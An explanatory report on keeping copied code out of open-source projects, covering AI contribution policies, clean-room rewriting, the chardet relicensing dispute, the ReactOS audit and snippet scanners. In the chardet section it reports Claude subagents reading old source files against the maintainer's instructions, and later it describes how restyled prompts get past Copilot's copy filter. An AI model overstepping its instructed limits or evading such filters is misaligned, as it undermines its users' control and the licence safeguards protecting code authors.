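Wine relies largely on people to declare what they have seen, but there is sometimes other evidence, such as a work history at Microsoft or a signed non-disclosure agreement. A user of Wine's forum wrote in *Legal Issues* that the lead maintainer also watches for code that works perfectly from the start, without the usual mistakes and corrections, and that Wine's maintainers have removed code that a few people tried to sneak in. If this one user's account is accurate, the sign is less useful now, because a coding agent can produce a complete, polished patch without anyone having seen the Windows source.

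A contributor who uses a model may leave no evidence of it outside their own computer. Debian's developers disagreed about whether a ban would still be worthwhile. Supporters admitted that it could be a challenge to enforce, but called it "a statement of intent" that they trusted the community to follow. Another proposal described a ban as counter-productive and unenforceable. Even the proposal that opposed language models on climate grounds said that their use is hard or impossible to detect.

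Trust may work reasonably well among people who know each other and care about the project's rules. It works less well with strangers, as the kernel's disclosure rule showed, and a ban gives them a stronger reason to hide their use of AI. A ban also excludes careful contributors who admit to using a model for ten lines, but not those who use one for a thousand and don't disclose it.

Some maintainers have stopped asking whether contributors used AI. Under AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that projects can copy, maintainers promise not to police what contributors do on their own machines. Contributors must understand and test everything they submit, and notes about AI tools are forbidden. Maintainers may close a contribution they believe is AI-generated without explaining in detail, and they apologise in advance for wrong guesses. This may spare reviewers some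 arguments, but it is a poor policy for provenance because it leaves no record of which patches came from a model.

An imperfect ban can still be useful. A NetBSD developer who learns that a patch came from a model can refuse it without having to find the program it might have copied. Some contributors will also obey the rule voluntarily, which slightly reduces the risk. But if an undisclosed AI-assisted patch contains someone else's function, the ban gives the project no defence to infringement. At best, it helps show that the infringement was innocent, which may reduce the damages.

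## Clean-room rewriting and the chardet dispute

Wine turns away programmers who have read the Windows source, so it loses their knowledge of how Windows behaves. In a clean room, such programmers study the old program and describe what it does. Other programmers, who have never seen its code, then write a new program from the description. Computer makers made the method famous in the 1980s. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a popular Python library, claimed to have achieved the same result with a coding agent and changed the library's licence on that basis.

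### How a clean room works

Suppose the maintainer in the calendar example wants to replace the 40 copied lines. One programmer reads the GPL function and writes a specification of its inputs, outputs and handling of unusual cases. It might include the rule that a monthly event on the 31st skips shorter months.

A reviewer, often a lawyer, then checks the specification for copied expression. The rule about the 31st can stay because it describes behaviour. Any pasted code would have to be removed, as would a list of the author's internal helper functions that keeps her names and order.

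A second programmer, who has never seen the GPL program, writes the new function from the specification alone. He asks any questions in writing, and the reviewer checks the answers too. Everyone keeps their drafts and messages.

If the scheduling program's author later complains that the new function resembles hers, the maintainer can show that the second programmer never had her code. Any resemblance must then come from the task itself, from chance, or from something the reviewer missed in the specification. The maintainer can produce the specification for inspection.

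### What the courts have accepted

The best-known clean-room projects rewrote the BIOS of the IBM PC, the built-in software that starts the machine and lets programs use its hardware. IBM had printed the source code in a manual, so many engineers had read it. Willison (2026) says in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that Compaq had one team write a specification of the BIOS in 1982 and another team build a new one from it. Phoenix Technologies used the same method and licensed its BIOS to other manufacturers. No court appears to have ruled on either version.

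In *NEC v. Intel*, decided by a federal judge in California in 1989, NEC used a clean room to produce evidence for its defence, not to develop its product. Intel had accused NEC of copying its microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor, and NEC's engineer had studied Intel's microcode. During the lawsuit, NEC hired an outsider to write compatible microcode without seeing Intel's. His version resembled Intel's in many of the same ways as NEC's product did, which suggested that the similarities came from the hardware and the required behaviour. The judge found no infringement.

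Altai's employee Arney had copied code into OSCAR, and the company used a clean room to replace it. Altai locked away Arney's copy of the old source, excluded him from the project, and gave eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR a description of what the new code had to do. The appeals court held in 1992 that the rewritten version did not infringe, although Altai still had to pay damages for the earlier one.

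A clean room is evidence that code was written independently, but the law does not require one. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), engineers had repeatedly copied Sony's PlayStation BIOS while working out how to imitate it, though the finished product contained none of Sony's code. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use. The programmer antirez has called the clean room "just an optimization in case of litigation". That is roughly right, but a clean room can be very valuable to a company facing a rich opponent.

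### A new chardet in five days

Text files often don't record which character encoding they use, so a program that opens one may have to guess. Chardet makes that guess for Python programs and has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting Mozilla's C++ detector to Python, and released it under the Lesser GPL (LGPL). This licence lets programs under other licences use a library, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the library must keep that version under the LGPL.

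Pilgrim withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. In 2015, Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library but could not because of its licence. In 2021, Blanchard complained that "we don't really have a way to relicense it" (quoted in Corbet, *The relicensing of chardet*, 2026).

In February 2026, Blanchard had Claude Code write a replacement for chardet from his requirements, which took five days. He released it on 2 March as version 7.0.0, with the same name and public functions but under the MIT licence. It ran 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0.

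Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and opened an issue titled "No right to relicense this project". He argued that the claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

Blanchard conceded that nobody had separated the people who knew the old code from those writing the new code. But he called clean-room methods "a means to an end", and said he could show by direct measurement that the new code was independent. He also wrote that he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree" and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code.

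### What Claude had seen

That account was incomplete. Willison noticed that the published plan for the rewrite referred to one of the old files. Blanchard then went through the transcripts and published a log of every time Claude had accessed old source code.

On the first day, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for a particular task) tried to list the files in his local copy of old chardet. He refused permission and moved the new repository elsewhere. But Claude read old code in five later sessions:

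| Date | What Claude read | Whose idea | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February, two sessions | `charsets.py` | Blanchard's | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py`, `languages.py` | Blanchard's | Links between languages and encodings, character substitutions |
| 26 February | `__init__.py`, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | Claude's, for a speed comparison | Parameter names and types |
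| 27 February | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py`, in full | Subagents' | A threshold, a table of encoding names, default settings |

Blanchard writes in his summary that subagents read old source code in three sessions "despite my instructions", but this doesn't match his log. He asked for the old code to be read in three of the five sessions. In the other two, Claude consulted it to carry out a different request.

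The last session is the most serious, because `universaldetector.py` contains design patterns that go back to Mozilla. Blanchard admits that this was "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid". It helps his case that he had committed the whole detection engine two days earlier, and that this session dealt only with keeping old function parameters working.

He also argues that he wrote the files Claude read and can license his own work as he likes. This is convincing for `create_language_model.py`, since all 31 commits to it are his. It is weaker for `universaldetector.py`. Git attributes 510 of its 567 lines to him, but it attributes each line to whoever last changed it, even if that person only renamed a variable. Some of those 510 lines may therefore still be largely the original author's expression.

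Claude had also been exposed to chardet in training, according to Blanchard. He asked it to describe the old program without any source code or web access. It explained the arrangement of the detectors, the tables that track valid byte sequences and the way the program breaks ties, but it left out several detectors, got a formula wrong and invented names for things that have none in the code. Blanchard concluded that it had learned the architecture thoroughly but could not reliably reproduce the source. A single recall test supports only the first part of that conclusion, because a model may reproduce a passage under one prompt and not under another.

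### What the similarity scores show

Blanchard's main evidence came from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that teachers use on student programs. It ignores names and formatting, converts each program into tokens, and looks for runs of tokens that the programs share. It measured an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. It found three matches, totalling 47 tokens. Two were ordinary import statements and command-line setup, and the third paired a list of language codes with some unrelated variables.

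The average means very little because version 6.0.0 had about 283,000 lines of generated language data, which dominate the calculation. JPlag's average similarity between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 was only 3.3%, even though the detection code had carried over unchanged. The maximum for that pair was 80%, so the maximum is the better measure, and the 1.30% maximum is still very low.

A second tool, Copydetect, found a 10% match between `universaldetector.py` and its replacement. Part of the match was the public interface, which Blanchard had deliberately kept. The rest included code for counting zero bytes and a table of equivalent encodings, which he attributes to the nature of the task.

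These tools detect copied text, but a program can derive from another without sharing any. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp, which would leave little measurable similarity, although most people would still call the result derived. Pilgrim's first version of chardet was itself a port from C++ to Python, so few lines can have matched the original, yet it inherited its licence from Mozilla.

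In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents six copyleft Python projects to rewrite, leaving the original in the agent's working folder. In the main experiment, three agents each rewrote every project from scratch three times. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity on JPlag and six scored below 5%. Rewrites of unrelated projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own original. So an agent with access to the original code can still produce a rewrite that JPlag scores can't distinguish from unrelated work.

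The scores also varied widely between runs. Claude rewrote one project, a tool for setting up private networks, three times from the same prompt and scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Somebody who wanted a low score could run the agent a few times and publish the lowest-scoring result. Blanchard has published his sessions, so readers can check whether he discarded earlier attempts. His score of 1.30% is also slightly lower than any in the study.

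Moumoula and colleagues then looked for subtler traces, such as distinctive constants and calls to outside libraries. The rewrites retained 44.5% of these on average, while independent versions of each project, written by one of the researchers, contained 49.7%. The comparison is rough, since it relies on one author and one version per project, but as in *NEC v. Intel*, it suggests that two programs for the same job share a lot and that only an independent version shows how much. This supports Blanchard on the encoding table as much as the JPlag results count against him.

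### The legal argument

Under American law, a program can infringe copyright by copying an older program's structure, even if every line is new. Many American courts now use the test for software set out in *Altai*. The court first describes the older program at several levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines. It then filters out what copyright doesn't protect, including ideas, standard techniques and anything that efficiency or compatibility requires, and compares the rest with the newer program.

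Older versions of chardet ran dozens of detectors side by side, each stepping through the text and keeping its own confidence score. Version 7 sends the text through 12 stages, each of which either gives an answer or eliminates some candidates. Both rule out encodings in which the bytes would be invalid and score the rest statistically, but so do the detectors from Google and IBM and the newer one in Firefox. A court would probably treat this shared approach as a technique that copyright doesn't protect.

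Richard Fontana, a co-author of LGPLv3, wrote in late March that he saw no basis for concluding that chardet 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected expression that survived from earlier versions. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Meeker writes that Fontana is probably right. She also suggests that AI can serve as a "neutral actor" between the person who writes the specification and the one who reimplements the program. That is hard to accept of a model that could describe the old program from memory.

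On the public evidence, Pilgrim has the weaker legal case. Exposure to the original code makes copying easier to infer, but he would still have to show what Blanchard or Claude copied. Blanchard overstates some of his arguments too. He says that courts have "upheld" the IBM BIOS clones, and he treats low similarity scores as proof that version 7 is independent, when they mainly show that nobody has found a problem.

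A separate objection was that the rewrite kept the chardet name. Corbet thought a new module called "detectchar" would have drawn far less criticism. Blanchard replied that keeping the name gave every user the faster version automatically. Meeker treats the name as a trademark question, and points out that chardet's reputation by 2026 may have owed as much to Blanchard as to anyone.

### What has happened since

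Fontana questioned only the use of an MIT licence for code that a model had written almost entirely and that perhaps nobody owned. Blanchard responded by switching to 0BSD, which doesn't require credit. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 24 March and applies it to all earlier 7.x releases.

Distributors had to decide whether to ship the new version. Beasley (2026) wrote on Fedora's legal list that he could keep Fedora on version 6.0.0 for quite a while. Fontana replied that Fedora doesn't usually second-guess a project's relicensing, and that Red Hat faced the same question elsewhere.

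Bradley Kuhn, posting as bkuhn, said that the Software Freedom Conservancy was analysing the case and would publish its results, but that this would take a long time. He advised commercial users of chardet to call their lawyers in the meantime. The Conservancy does not appear to have published anything yet, and nobody appears to have sued.

Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) argued in November that AI rewrites allow anyone to relicense any open-source code, though no court has held this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) makes the narrower claim that such rewrites are now technically and economically feasible. It points out that reimplementing GCC or the Linux kernel would once have taken skilled engineers years. The expense usually stopped people from writing competing programs from scratch, which copyleft never prevented.

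Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reported in November that Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's newer computers, was dropping the MIT licence for the GPL after finding what it considered licence laundering with language models. The GPL gives Asahi stronger terms to enforce against a rewrite that copies its expression, but no more control than MIT did over a rewrite that takes only its ideas.

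### Splitting the work between two models

A project could try to restore the missing separation by having one model write the specification and another write the code. Hanmongkolchai's 2025 experiment was a first attempt at this. Comments written by Gemini more than doubled the score of Comma, a model trained on permissively licensed data. The method also raised StarCoder2 Instruct's score from 35% to 42% on detailed instructions. The score of Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 55% to 69%, above the 58% Gemini scored alone.

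These results show that the division of labour can work. They do not show that it produces independent code, because the tasks were small edits and there was no old program to keep from the second model. Two of Hanmongkolchai's examples suggest how a real separation could fail.

In one task, the models had to add a check for special characters to a password tester. Gemini's comments gave a name for the list of characters, suggested which ones to include, and described the loop step by step. Phi-4 and Comma, each serving as the second model, followed these comments almost exactly. If Gemini had taken those details from someone else's program, the second model would have copied them without seeing that program. In a traditional clean room, the reviewer's job is to catch such copying.

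The other example was the fast inverse square root function from Quake. GPT-4o mini first wrote instructions that mentioned a "magic number" without giving its value, and StarCoder2 filled in 0x5F3759DF, the constant from Quake. Copyright probably doesn't protect a single number, and the rest of StarCoder2's code was less like Quake's than when it worked without instructions, but the supposedly clean model had clearly been exposed to the original.

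*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar separation to whole repositories. An agent derived behavioural specifications and tests from each program. The researchers' software then hid the source, and the agent rebuilt the program from the specifications, revising it until it passed the tests. The best detector that could handle the full benchmark scored 0.66 at telling these rewrites from independent programs in the same field. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

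Hu and colleagues call this "laundering" and count every rewrite as derived because the agent started from the source. Their label describes how the code was made. Under copyright law, a rewrite from a specification that contains only behaviour may still be lawful, since that is how a clean room works. The poor detection scores don't show how many of the rewrites kept protected expression, but they suggest that an outsider can't determine whether a rewrite did so by running a similarity tool.

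### What a model-based clean room would have to show

Because the finished code reveals so little, most of the evidence has to come from the process. Moumoula and colleagues recommend enforcing the separation in the agent's workspace and recording it. Blanchard's instructions did not stop subagents from fetching old files from GitHub. He could have run Claude Code on a machine with no copy of old chardet, blocked every network connection except the one to the model, and kept the full session log as proof.

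The specification needs the same care as in a human clean room. An agent that has read the old program should write the specification in one session, a person should check it for copied expression, and an agent in a fresh session should receive only the approved text. The project should keep every version and report how many rewrites it generated and why it chose the one it published. It should also compare the structure of the published code with that of the original and of independent programs for the same task.

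Training data is the hardest part. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proposes a strict standard based on how likely the user would have been to produce something substantially similar with a model trained without the original work. Hardly anyone can run that test, because it requires training a second model for every program somebody wants to replace. A project can instead give the model the openings of several old files, measure how closely its continuations match the originals, and consider another model if they match well. Poor recall would be useful evidence, though not proof, that the model has not memorised the code.

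These steps would make a model-based clean room more credible for a company's private program, whose source code probably wasn't in the model's training data, than for a public library like chardet. The maintainer of a well-known library can keep the old code out of the workspace but usually can't show that the model wasn't trained on it.

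## Provenance audits and code scanning

Sign-offs, contracts and clean-room records all come from the people who submit the code. Some projects also investigate for themselves by researching a contribution's origin before accepting it, comparing it with known code, or auditing everything they have already merged. This takes far more work than collecting contributors' assurances, and the Eclipse Foundation, which used to do unusually thorough checks, dropped a large part of them in 2019.

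### How Eclipse reviews code

Companies build products on Eclipse projects and want some assurance that the code is clean, so the foundation employs a team of intellectual property specialists. The current handbook of the Eclipse Foundation (2026) describes the review of an outside contribution roughly as follows:

1. The contributor signs Eclipse's contributor agreement and submits the code under their legal name.
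2. A committer (a developer who can merge code) decides whether it needs further investigation. It does if it has more than 1,000 lines, contains cryptography, has a different licence from the project, or includes or builds on copied code.
3. If so, the committer asks the specialists for a review before merging it.
4. The specialists examine the source. The project can't publish a release containing the code until they approve it.

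Committers can add their own work without this review. When an existing program moves to Eclipse, the specialists review all of it. An older version of the handbook chapter, the Eclipse Foundation's *Intellectual Property*, says the specialists "research the source of all code". They start with a quick look and, if they find nothing serious, let developers begin work while the full review continues.

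The threshold used to be 250 lines. *The Eclipse IP Process* says the Eclipse Foundation raised it because it was satisfied with past contributions below 1,000 lines. The higher threshold saves the specialists' time for large contributions, but they would not see the 40-line calendar function unless a committer became suspicious.

### What Eclipse stopped checking in 2019

Eclipse projects also depend on third-party libraries, which in turn depend on others. Under the original policy, the specialists checked every library's licence and provenance and scanned it for anomalies. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse IP Policy*, these reviews took "days, weeks, and months", and developers could not commit any code that referred to a library until its review was complete.

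The foundation first let some projects use a library after a quick check while the full review continued. It later let projects choose between the full review (Type B) and a licence check alone (Type A), and many chose Type A.

In October 2019, the Eclipse Foundation's board dropped the provenance check and the anomaly scan for third-party code that a project uses unmodified, unless there is some special concern. *Update to the Eclipse IP Policy* (Beaton, 2019) explains that the process dated from 2004, lacked automation and could not keep up with frequent releases. The process was also impossible to apply to systems like NPM, where a JavaScript program may pull in hundreds of small packages. The full review remained for project code and for third-party code that a project modifies.

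Today, a program called the Eclipse Dash License Tool does most of the licence checking. It looks up each library in Eclipse's own database, then in ClearlyDefined, a public database of licence information. ClearlyDefined scores each entry's licence data. The tool accepts a library if its score is at least 60 and all the licences found are approved and consistent with each other. It sends everything else to the specialists.

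This is a reasonable way to find incompatible licences, but it would accept the calendar library because of its MIT licence. The old provenance check might have caught the copied function, though nobody seems to have published how often it found problems.

### Apache's and Debian's checks

The Apache Software Foundation has a clearance procedure for existing code that outsiders donate. The receiving project records who owns the code, confirms that the foundation has the signed software grant, and checks that the licences of any bundled material allow redistribution. It then announces the result to the foundation's Incubator, whose members normally have 72 hours to object. The procedure catches missing signatures and dependencies with incompatible licences. It doesn't require anyone to investigate whether the donor copied some of the code, so Apache relies mainly on the donor's word for that.

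Debian reviews packages when they first enter its archive. The person who prepares a package lists its copyright holders and licences in a file, and a small team of volunteers compares that list with the notices in the source. They reject the package if the list is incomplete or a licence doesn't meet Debian's guidelines. They check notices thoroughly and often find a forgotten file under another licence. But later versions of an accepted package usually skip this review, and reviewers have nothing to compare when a function was copied without a notice.

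### The allegation against ReactOS

ReactOS, the Windows-compatible operating system, is the best-known example of a project that audited code it had already merged. On 17 January 2006 the developer Hartmut Birr announced that he was leaving the project. When asked why, Birr (2006) said he had compared ReactOS with disassembled code from Windows 2000 and XP, and believed that some developers were disassembling Windows to write their own versions of its code.

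When asked for evidence, he posted a side-by-side comparison of a short routine that runs whenever a program calls the kernel. The two versions checked the stack the same way, saved the processor's state in the same order, and used the same marker value, 0xbadb0d00, although ReactOS normally used markers such as 0xdeadbeef.

The routine's author agreed that the two were nearly the same. He said he had looked at the disassembly and copied the stack check, but that there was only one way to write it. He also said that Windows fixed the layout of the saved data, and that anyone who had analysed many Windows crash reports would know the marker. These are fairly good arguments about copyright, which gives little protection to code that must take a particular form for compatibility. But he had read the original and written the replacement himself, so these arguments didn't resolve the complaint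 about method.

ReactOS had a policy on reverse engineering, but its developers disagreed about what it allowed. One wanted to remove and rewrite the offending code without expelling a first-time offender. Another wanted to revoke the offender's access at once. He said he did not usually disassemble Windows to check contributions, so he had to be able to trust his colleagues.

### The halt and the audit

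On 24 January, ReactOS developers with access to the repository voted to suspend public access to the repository, forum and mailing lists. Edwards (2006), the project's coordinator, wrote that a question about development methods had "mushroomed" into the larger question of whether the whole project was tainted if some developers had once had leaked Windows source code. Feller, in *ReactOS suspends development for source code review*, reported that the project had about 3 million lines to review and expected to lose about a year. Edwards told Feller that nobody believed the project contained code pasted from a leak.

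ReactOS announced in a public letter that its developers must use the clean-room method. It promised to audit the entire source and rewrite any code not written that way, and it required major contributors to sign its policy. Four developers had privately told the project which parts of the leaked source they had seen. They could stay, but could not work on the corresponding parts of ReactOS.

The auditors needed some way to recognise suspicious code. On 28 January, Edwards proposed treating a function as unclean if it had any of these features:

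- It passed values for arguments whose meaning was officially "unknown".
- No public documentation of it existed.
- No test cases for it were available.
- It contained unexplained constants.
- It used too many "goto" statements, which make a program jump to another line and are common in code reconstructed from disassembly.

The ReactOS audit exempted functions of five lines or fewer and those that followed official documentation step by step. One programmer objected to the "goto" criterion because he often used "goto" for ordinary error handling. A ReactOS developer replied that the criteria were meant to select code for closer examination, not to condemn it automatically.

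In February the developers debated whether to reopen the repository completely or lock each section until somebody had audited it. They put both options to a vote (ReactOS, 2006), and the project went on to lock files. The review of a file began with its author, and one developer explained in ReactOS's *Vote* thread that the project would have to take the author's word on whether the code needed auditing. If nobody could reach the author, the code counted as unknown and had to be audited. Any developer could remove a lock, so the locks served mainly as reminders.

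Internet News' *Open Source Windows Clone Coming Soon?* reported that the audited share of the project's code rose from 15% in February to 95% in August 2006. The audit moved this quickly partly because the project fast-tracked components that nobody could have copied from Windows, such as its own build tool. A participant on WineHQ's mailing list expected the last few percent to take much longer, because any tainted code would be there.

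In September 2007, 20 months after the halt, the audit was still unfinished. Bragin (2007) explained in *Audit* that he had asked for the progress bar to be removed from the project's front page because a single percentage could not measure the work. He also considered an outside reviewer "a must", but planned to find one later. ReactOS does not appear to have published a final report.

### What the ReactOS audit achieved

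OSnews carried a statement from ReactOS's leader that the audit had found no illegal code so far, with about 3% left to check. A commenter who described himself as a former ReactOS developer disputed this, saying that a boot sector copied from Windows was still there and that the auditors had marked it clean. Years later, OSnews' *ReactOS a ripoff of the Windows Research Kernel claims Microsoft kernel engineer* reported a Microsoft engineer's allegation that ReactOS used the same names as Microsoft's code for internal functions that Microsoft had never made public. Neither allegation has been tested in court, and Microsoft does not appear to have sued.

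In *Code audit*, Hailfinger (2007) quoted a Wine developer who said that Wine would accept nothing that looked as if it came from ReactOS until an independent organisation had audited it.

Caution about the ReactOS audit was reasonable. The auditors were mostly judging their own project, and they looked for signs of a bad process because few of them could compare the code with the original. One critic on the ReactOS mailing list pointed out that code could fail because it looked stupid. It was probably a worse problem that disassembled code could pass if a developer tidied it up and explained its constants. Still, the project survived, and the audit gave it clearer rules and a list of code to rewrite.

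### How licence and snippet scanners work

Licence scanners automate the part of a review that depends on notices by searching each file for known licence texts, copyright lines and standard labels such as "SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT". They are fast and fairly accurate when a notice exists, but often there is none. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 17,000 repositories, models and datasets connected with AI software and found that 35.4% declared no licence.

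Snippet scanners compare code with an index of known code and ignore notices. Comparing every line with every public file would be too slow, so many scanners use winnowing, an algorithm that Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken published in 2003. Winnowing reduces each file to a small set of numbers called fingerprints.

Given the text "skip short", the scanner removes the space and lists every run of three letters. These runs are called k-grams, where k is the length, here 3. The scanner then turns each k-gram into a number called a hash. In this example, the hash is the sum of the letters' positions in the alphabet, so "ski" is 19 + 11 + 9 = 39. Real scanners use better hashes, which also depend on the order of the letters.

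| k-gram | ski | kip | ips | psh | sho | hor | ort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 39 | 36 | 44 | 43 | 42 | 41 | 53 |

The scanner slides a window over the hashes, four at a time, and keeps the smallest in each window:

| Hashes in the window | Minimum |
|---|---|
| 39, 36, 44, 43 | 36 |
| 36, 44, 43, 42 | 36 |
| 44, 43, 42, 41 | 41 |
| 43, 42, 41, 53 | 41 |

The fingerprints of "skip short" are therefore 36 and 41, and the scanner stores them with their positions. If another file contains "must skip short", the same procedure gives 50, 39, 36 and 41. Two of these match the stored fingerprints, so the scanner has found a candidate.

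Winnowing detects every shared run of at least k + w − 1 characters, where w is the number of hashes in a window. Here that is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. A shared run of six characters contains four consecutive k-grams, which fill a whole window, and identical windows have the same minimum hash. Winnowing may miss shorter runs. For example, "skip brief" has the fingerprints 27 and 20, neither of which matches "skip short", even though both phrases start with "skip".

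SCANOSS, an open-source scanner, uses k-grams of 30 characters and windows of 64 hashes, so the shortest match it is guaranteed to detect is 93 characters (30 + 64 − 1), or a few lines of code. With windows that long, a scanner has to store only about 3% of the hashes.

### What matching misses

A 40-line function might contain 1,000 letters and digits. Someone could avoid a guaranteed match with about 11 changes, one character in every stretch of 93. Renaming a single variable that appears throughout the function might be enough. Some tools, including JPlag, which Blanchard used on chardet, resist renaming by ignoring names, but this makes more unrelated functions look alike.

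Deeper changes are harder to detect. As the chardet dispute showed, translated or restructured code may share almost no text with the original.

A scanner also can't match code that is missing from its index. Even if Altai had scanned OSCAR against every public program, it would have found nothing, because Arney had copied private code.

Even a perfect match doesn't show who copied whom. When Torvalds searched the web for code from ctype.h, he found a project that had copied it from Linux. In the calendar example, a scan of the display's firmware would match both the GPL program and the MIT library. Commit dates would suggest that the GPL program came first, but a project can import code years after somebody wrote it, so the earliest public date isn't always the date of origin.

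Someone therefore has to examine each match, and people do not always agree. In their earlier study of links from AI assistants, Bifolco and colleagues had pairs of researchers judge whether generated snippets were so trivial that similar code could appear by chance. The pairs agreed on only 80% of the 755 snippets.

### Match filters in coding tools

AI-assisted code lacks much of the evidence these reviews depend on. A model usually reproduces a function without its licence notice, so a licence scanner has nothing to detect. ReactOS's auditors started by asking the author, but a contributor who used a model may not know where the code came from. The auditors' list of suspicious features doesn't help much, since models tend to write tidy, well-commented code whether or not they are copying. Reviewers therefore have to rely mostly on matching the code against existing code.

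Some coding tools check for matches before the contributor sees the code. GitHub's documentation has given the threshold for Copilot's check against public code as 65 lexemes (roughly, tokens), or about 150 characters. Users can block matching suggestions, or allow them and see a list of the matching repositories and their licences. GitHub updates the index only every few months, so the check may miss matches with recent code.

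Amazon Q Developer has a similar reference tracker, which can log matches or suppress them. Google's Gemini Code Assist cites sources that it quotes at length. Neither company seems to publish a precise threshold for a match or citation, so it is hard for a project to know what it means when none appears.

Small changes can defeat these filters too. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a language model from producing any exact copy of its training text, but the model still produced near-copies. Slightly changing the style of the prompt was often enough to get past the filter, and the same method worked on Copilot's filter. An honest contributor who asks for the project's own naming style may get a copied function with new variable names, which the filter may then miss.

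### CodeGenLink

*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes a Copilot extension that searches the web for the likely source of generated code. The extension uses a model with web search to find pages related to a snippet, extracts the code from those pages, and discards pages whose code falls below a similarity threshold. It then looks for a licence on the remaining pages.

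The researchers tested the tool on 201 programming tasks. The web search returned 541 links, but the reviewers considered only 43 of them highly relevant, and these covered 37 snippets. When the similarity check kept only pages that shared at least half of the snippet's lines, about nine in ten of the remaining links were relevant. With the threshold at 80%, all of them were.

The tool found a licence for 240 of the 541 links, or 44%, but got 17 of them wrong, usually because it reported a web page's licence as the code's. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials with no clear terms.

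These results give a contributor reason to take a strong match seriously, but an empty result is hard to interpret because the researchers could not measure how many true sources the tool missed. Half of the tasks came from an earlier study in which an assistant had supplied a relevant link, so they were probably easier than average. A matching page might itself contain AI-generated code, which CodeGenLink can't yet detect.

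### Eclipse's advice on AI

The Eclipse Foundation accepts AI-generated code and applies its usual review to it, including the 1,000-line rule. It asks committers to learn what sources a tool was trained on and to use any plagiarism checks the tool offers, though vendors rarely disclose training sources in detail. A person must approve every commit, even when an agent did the work.

Contributors should make a reasonable effort to disclose AI use, and the handbook suggests an "Assisted-by" line with the provider, model and version. Its rule of thumb is to disclose any help that one would credit if it came from a person. Trivial help, such as adding a loop, needs no disclosure. The Eclipse Foundation's *AI policy template* includes a draft that projects could adopt as their own policy. The draft says that contributors must verify "licensing compliance" but doesn't explain how.

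For files that are largely AI-generated, the handbook suggests a sample header that releases the generated parts under CC0, a public-domain dedication. This could make provenance harder to establish. The header is harmless if nobody owns those parts, but if the model reproduced a GPL function, the contributor has no right to release it under CC0, and every licence scanner that later reads the header will report the function as CC0.

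### How much checking a project can afford

An Eclipse-style investigation of every AI-assisted patch would overwhelm most projects. In the count for Linux 7.3, 1,884 changesets carried an "Assisted-by" line. If researching the origin of each took one hour, the work would occupy about five people full-time for a release cycle of roughly ten weeks. If contributors had used models for nearly half of all 18,533 changesets, as Airlie's guess might imply, it would take about 21 people. An hour is also optimistic, given how long Eclipse's full reviews used to take.

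Scanning takes much less work. If 1% of those 18,533 changesets produced a match, maintainers would have about 185 to examine. The true share could be higher, since GitHub's figure of less than 1% is for single suggestions and a patch may contain several. Most matches would probably be false alarms, as they were in GitHub's 2021 study.

Projects can then reserve the most laborious checks for the riskiest code. *DevLicOps* (2025), a framework for companies, similarly suggests quarantining AI-generated code and auditing it often in the most sensitive parts of a product, but doing little more than tagging it in less sensitive parts. An open-source project could instead choose its checks according to the task. Comparing a generated library with the one it replaces requires no index of the world's code and may take an afternoon. A three-line fix in an existing driver probably needs no more than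 an automatic scan.

Size alone is a poor guide to whether code was copied. In tests by Ding and colleagues, some models copied heavily when writing whole programs. Eclipse's 1,000-line rule would catch most of those programs, but it would miss a 300-line module copied from one of them. A contributor working with an agent can also easily split a large program into a dozen smaller patches.

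## Removing code of doubtful origin after it is merged

No safeguard catches everything, so some projects will discover copied code that they merged long ago. They then have to find every copy, work out what depends on it, delete or rewrite it, and deal with the releases that already contain it. Three well-known cases ended fairly well, partly for reasons that may not hold for AI-assisted code. In 2026 QEMU's developers decided which AI-assisted patches to accept based on how easily they could be removed.

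### How a removal works

Suppose the maintainer of the calendar library hears from the author of the GPL program. Git keeps every past version of the library, so the search is quick:

```
git log -S"misspelt comment"    # commits that added or removed this text
git blame -w -C -C recur.c      # the last commit to change each line
git grep next_occurrence        # everything that still uses the function
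```

The first command finds the patch that introduced the function. From its sign-off, if there is one, the maintainer can learn whom to ask and whose other patches to check. The second command shows how much of the original text survives, and the third shows what will break if the function is removed. Good records make this easier. QEMU's *Code provenance*, for example, tells people who revive an abandoned patch to keep the original author's sign-off and say where they found the patch.

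The maintainer may be able to keep the copied code. If it has a permissive licence, restoring the copyright and licence notice is usually enough, and some owners will grant permission when asked. Otherwise the maintainer deletes the code or finds someone to rewrite it, preferably a person who has never read the original.

Removing the function from copies already distributed is harder. It remains in old releases and in the Git history. Rewriting that history changes the identifier of every later commit and disrupts everyone who has a copy of the repository, so projects rarely do it. The Linux distribution and the display company have their own copies, and the maintainer can only warn them.

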